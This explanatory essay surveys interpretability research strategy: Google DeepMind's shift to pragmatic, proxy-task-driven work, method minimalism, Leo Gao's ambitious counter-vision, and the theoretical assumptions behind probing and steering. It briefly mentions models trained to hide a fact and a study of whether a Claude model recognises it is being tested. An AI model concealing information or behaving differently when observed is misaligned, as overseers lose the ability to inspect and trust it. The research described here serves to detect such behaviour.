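Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has stopped waiting for a complete theory. Nanda said in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin that he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. Late that year, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work directly on problems that matter for AI safety and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. For example, researchers might train a model to hide a fact and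 then test which methods uncover it.

The team recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only if those fail. It still welcomes curiosity-driven work, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether the work found anything. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

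A proxy task can serve as a partial anchor. If a new method uncovers the hidden fact in 70% of models and asking the model directly uncovers it in 65%, researchers know how little the method adds, whatever features turn out to be. But they can't infer from the score whether the method will work on the next model, or on one where the fact is hidden differently. They would need a theory for that, or many more proxy tasks.

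Leo Gao defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful circuits. A commenter on the pragmatic proposal points out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, but this doesn't help anyone decide which of today's theories to back. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position in between, arguing that each side is right about something important and misses something else.

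Another argument against choosing an anchor now is that early commitment narrows what researchers look for. In Sharkey's history, for example, neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998, yet interpretability researchers who expected one meaning per neuron were still puzzled by them two decades later. He also suspects that neuroscientists concentrate on activity because connection strengths in a brain are so hard to measure. Interpretability researchers inherited that emphasis on activations, although they can read every network weight exactly.

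However, researchers who decline to choose a theory still rely on one when they use ordinary probing or steering, because these methods assume that the relevant information lies along a direction. Prompting a model or reading its written reasoning requires no view about features. In BlueDot's puzzle, a linear probe fails to find whether the classifier represents countries, so a team using one might conclude that the information is missing. Writing down the assumption that the feature is linear would have given the team a reason to try a squared probe, which works.

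This reply supports stating and testing assumptions, which is compatible with the pragmatic approach, but it doesn't show that everyone should adopt the same theory. Because singular learning theory doesn't depend on the linear format, a team can assume that features are directions when it builds a probe and use learning coefficients to decide which training checkpoints to examine. It can later drop either assumption and keep the other, although if it stops treating some features as directions, it must also drop both superposition claims about those features.
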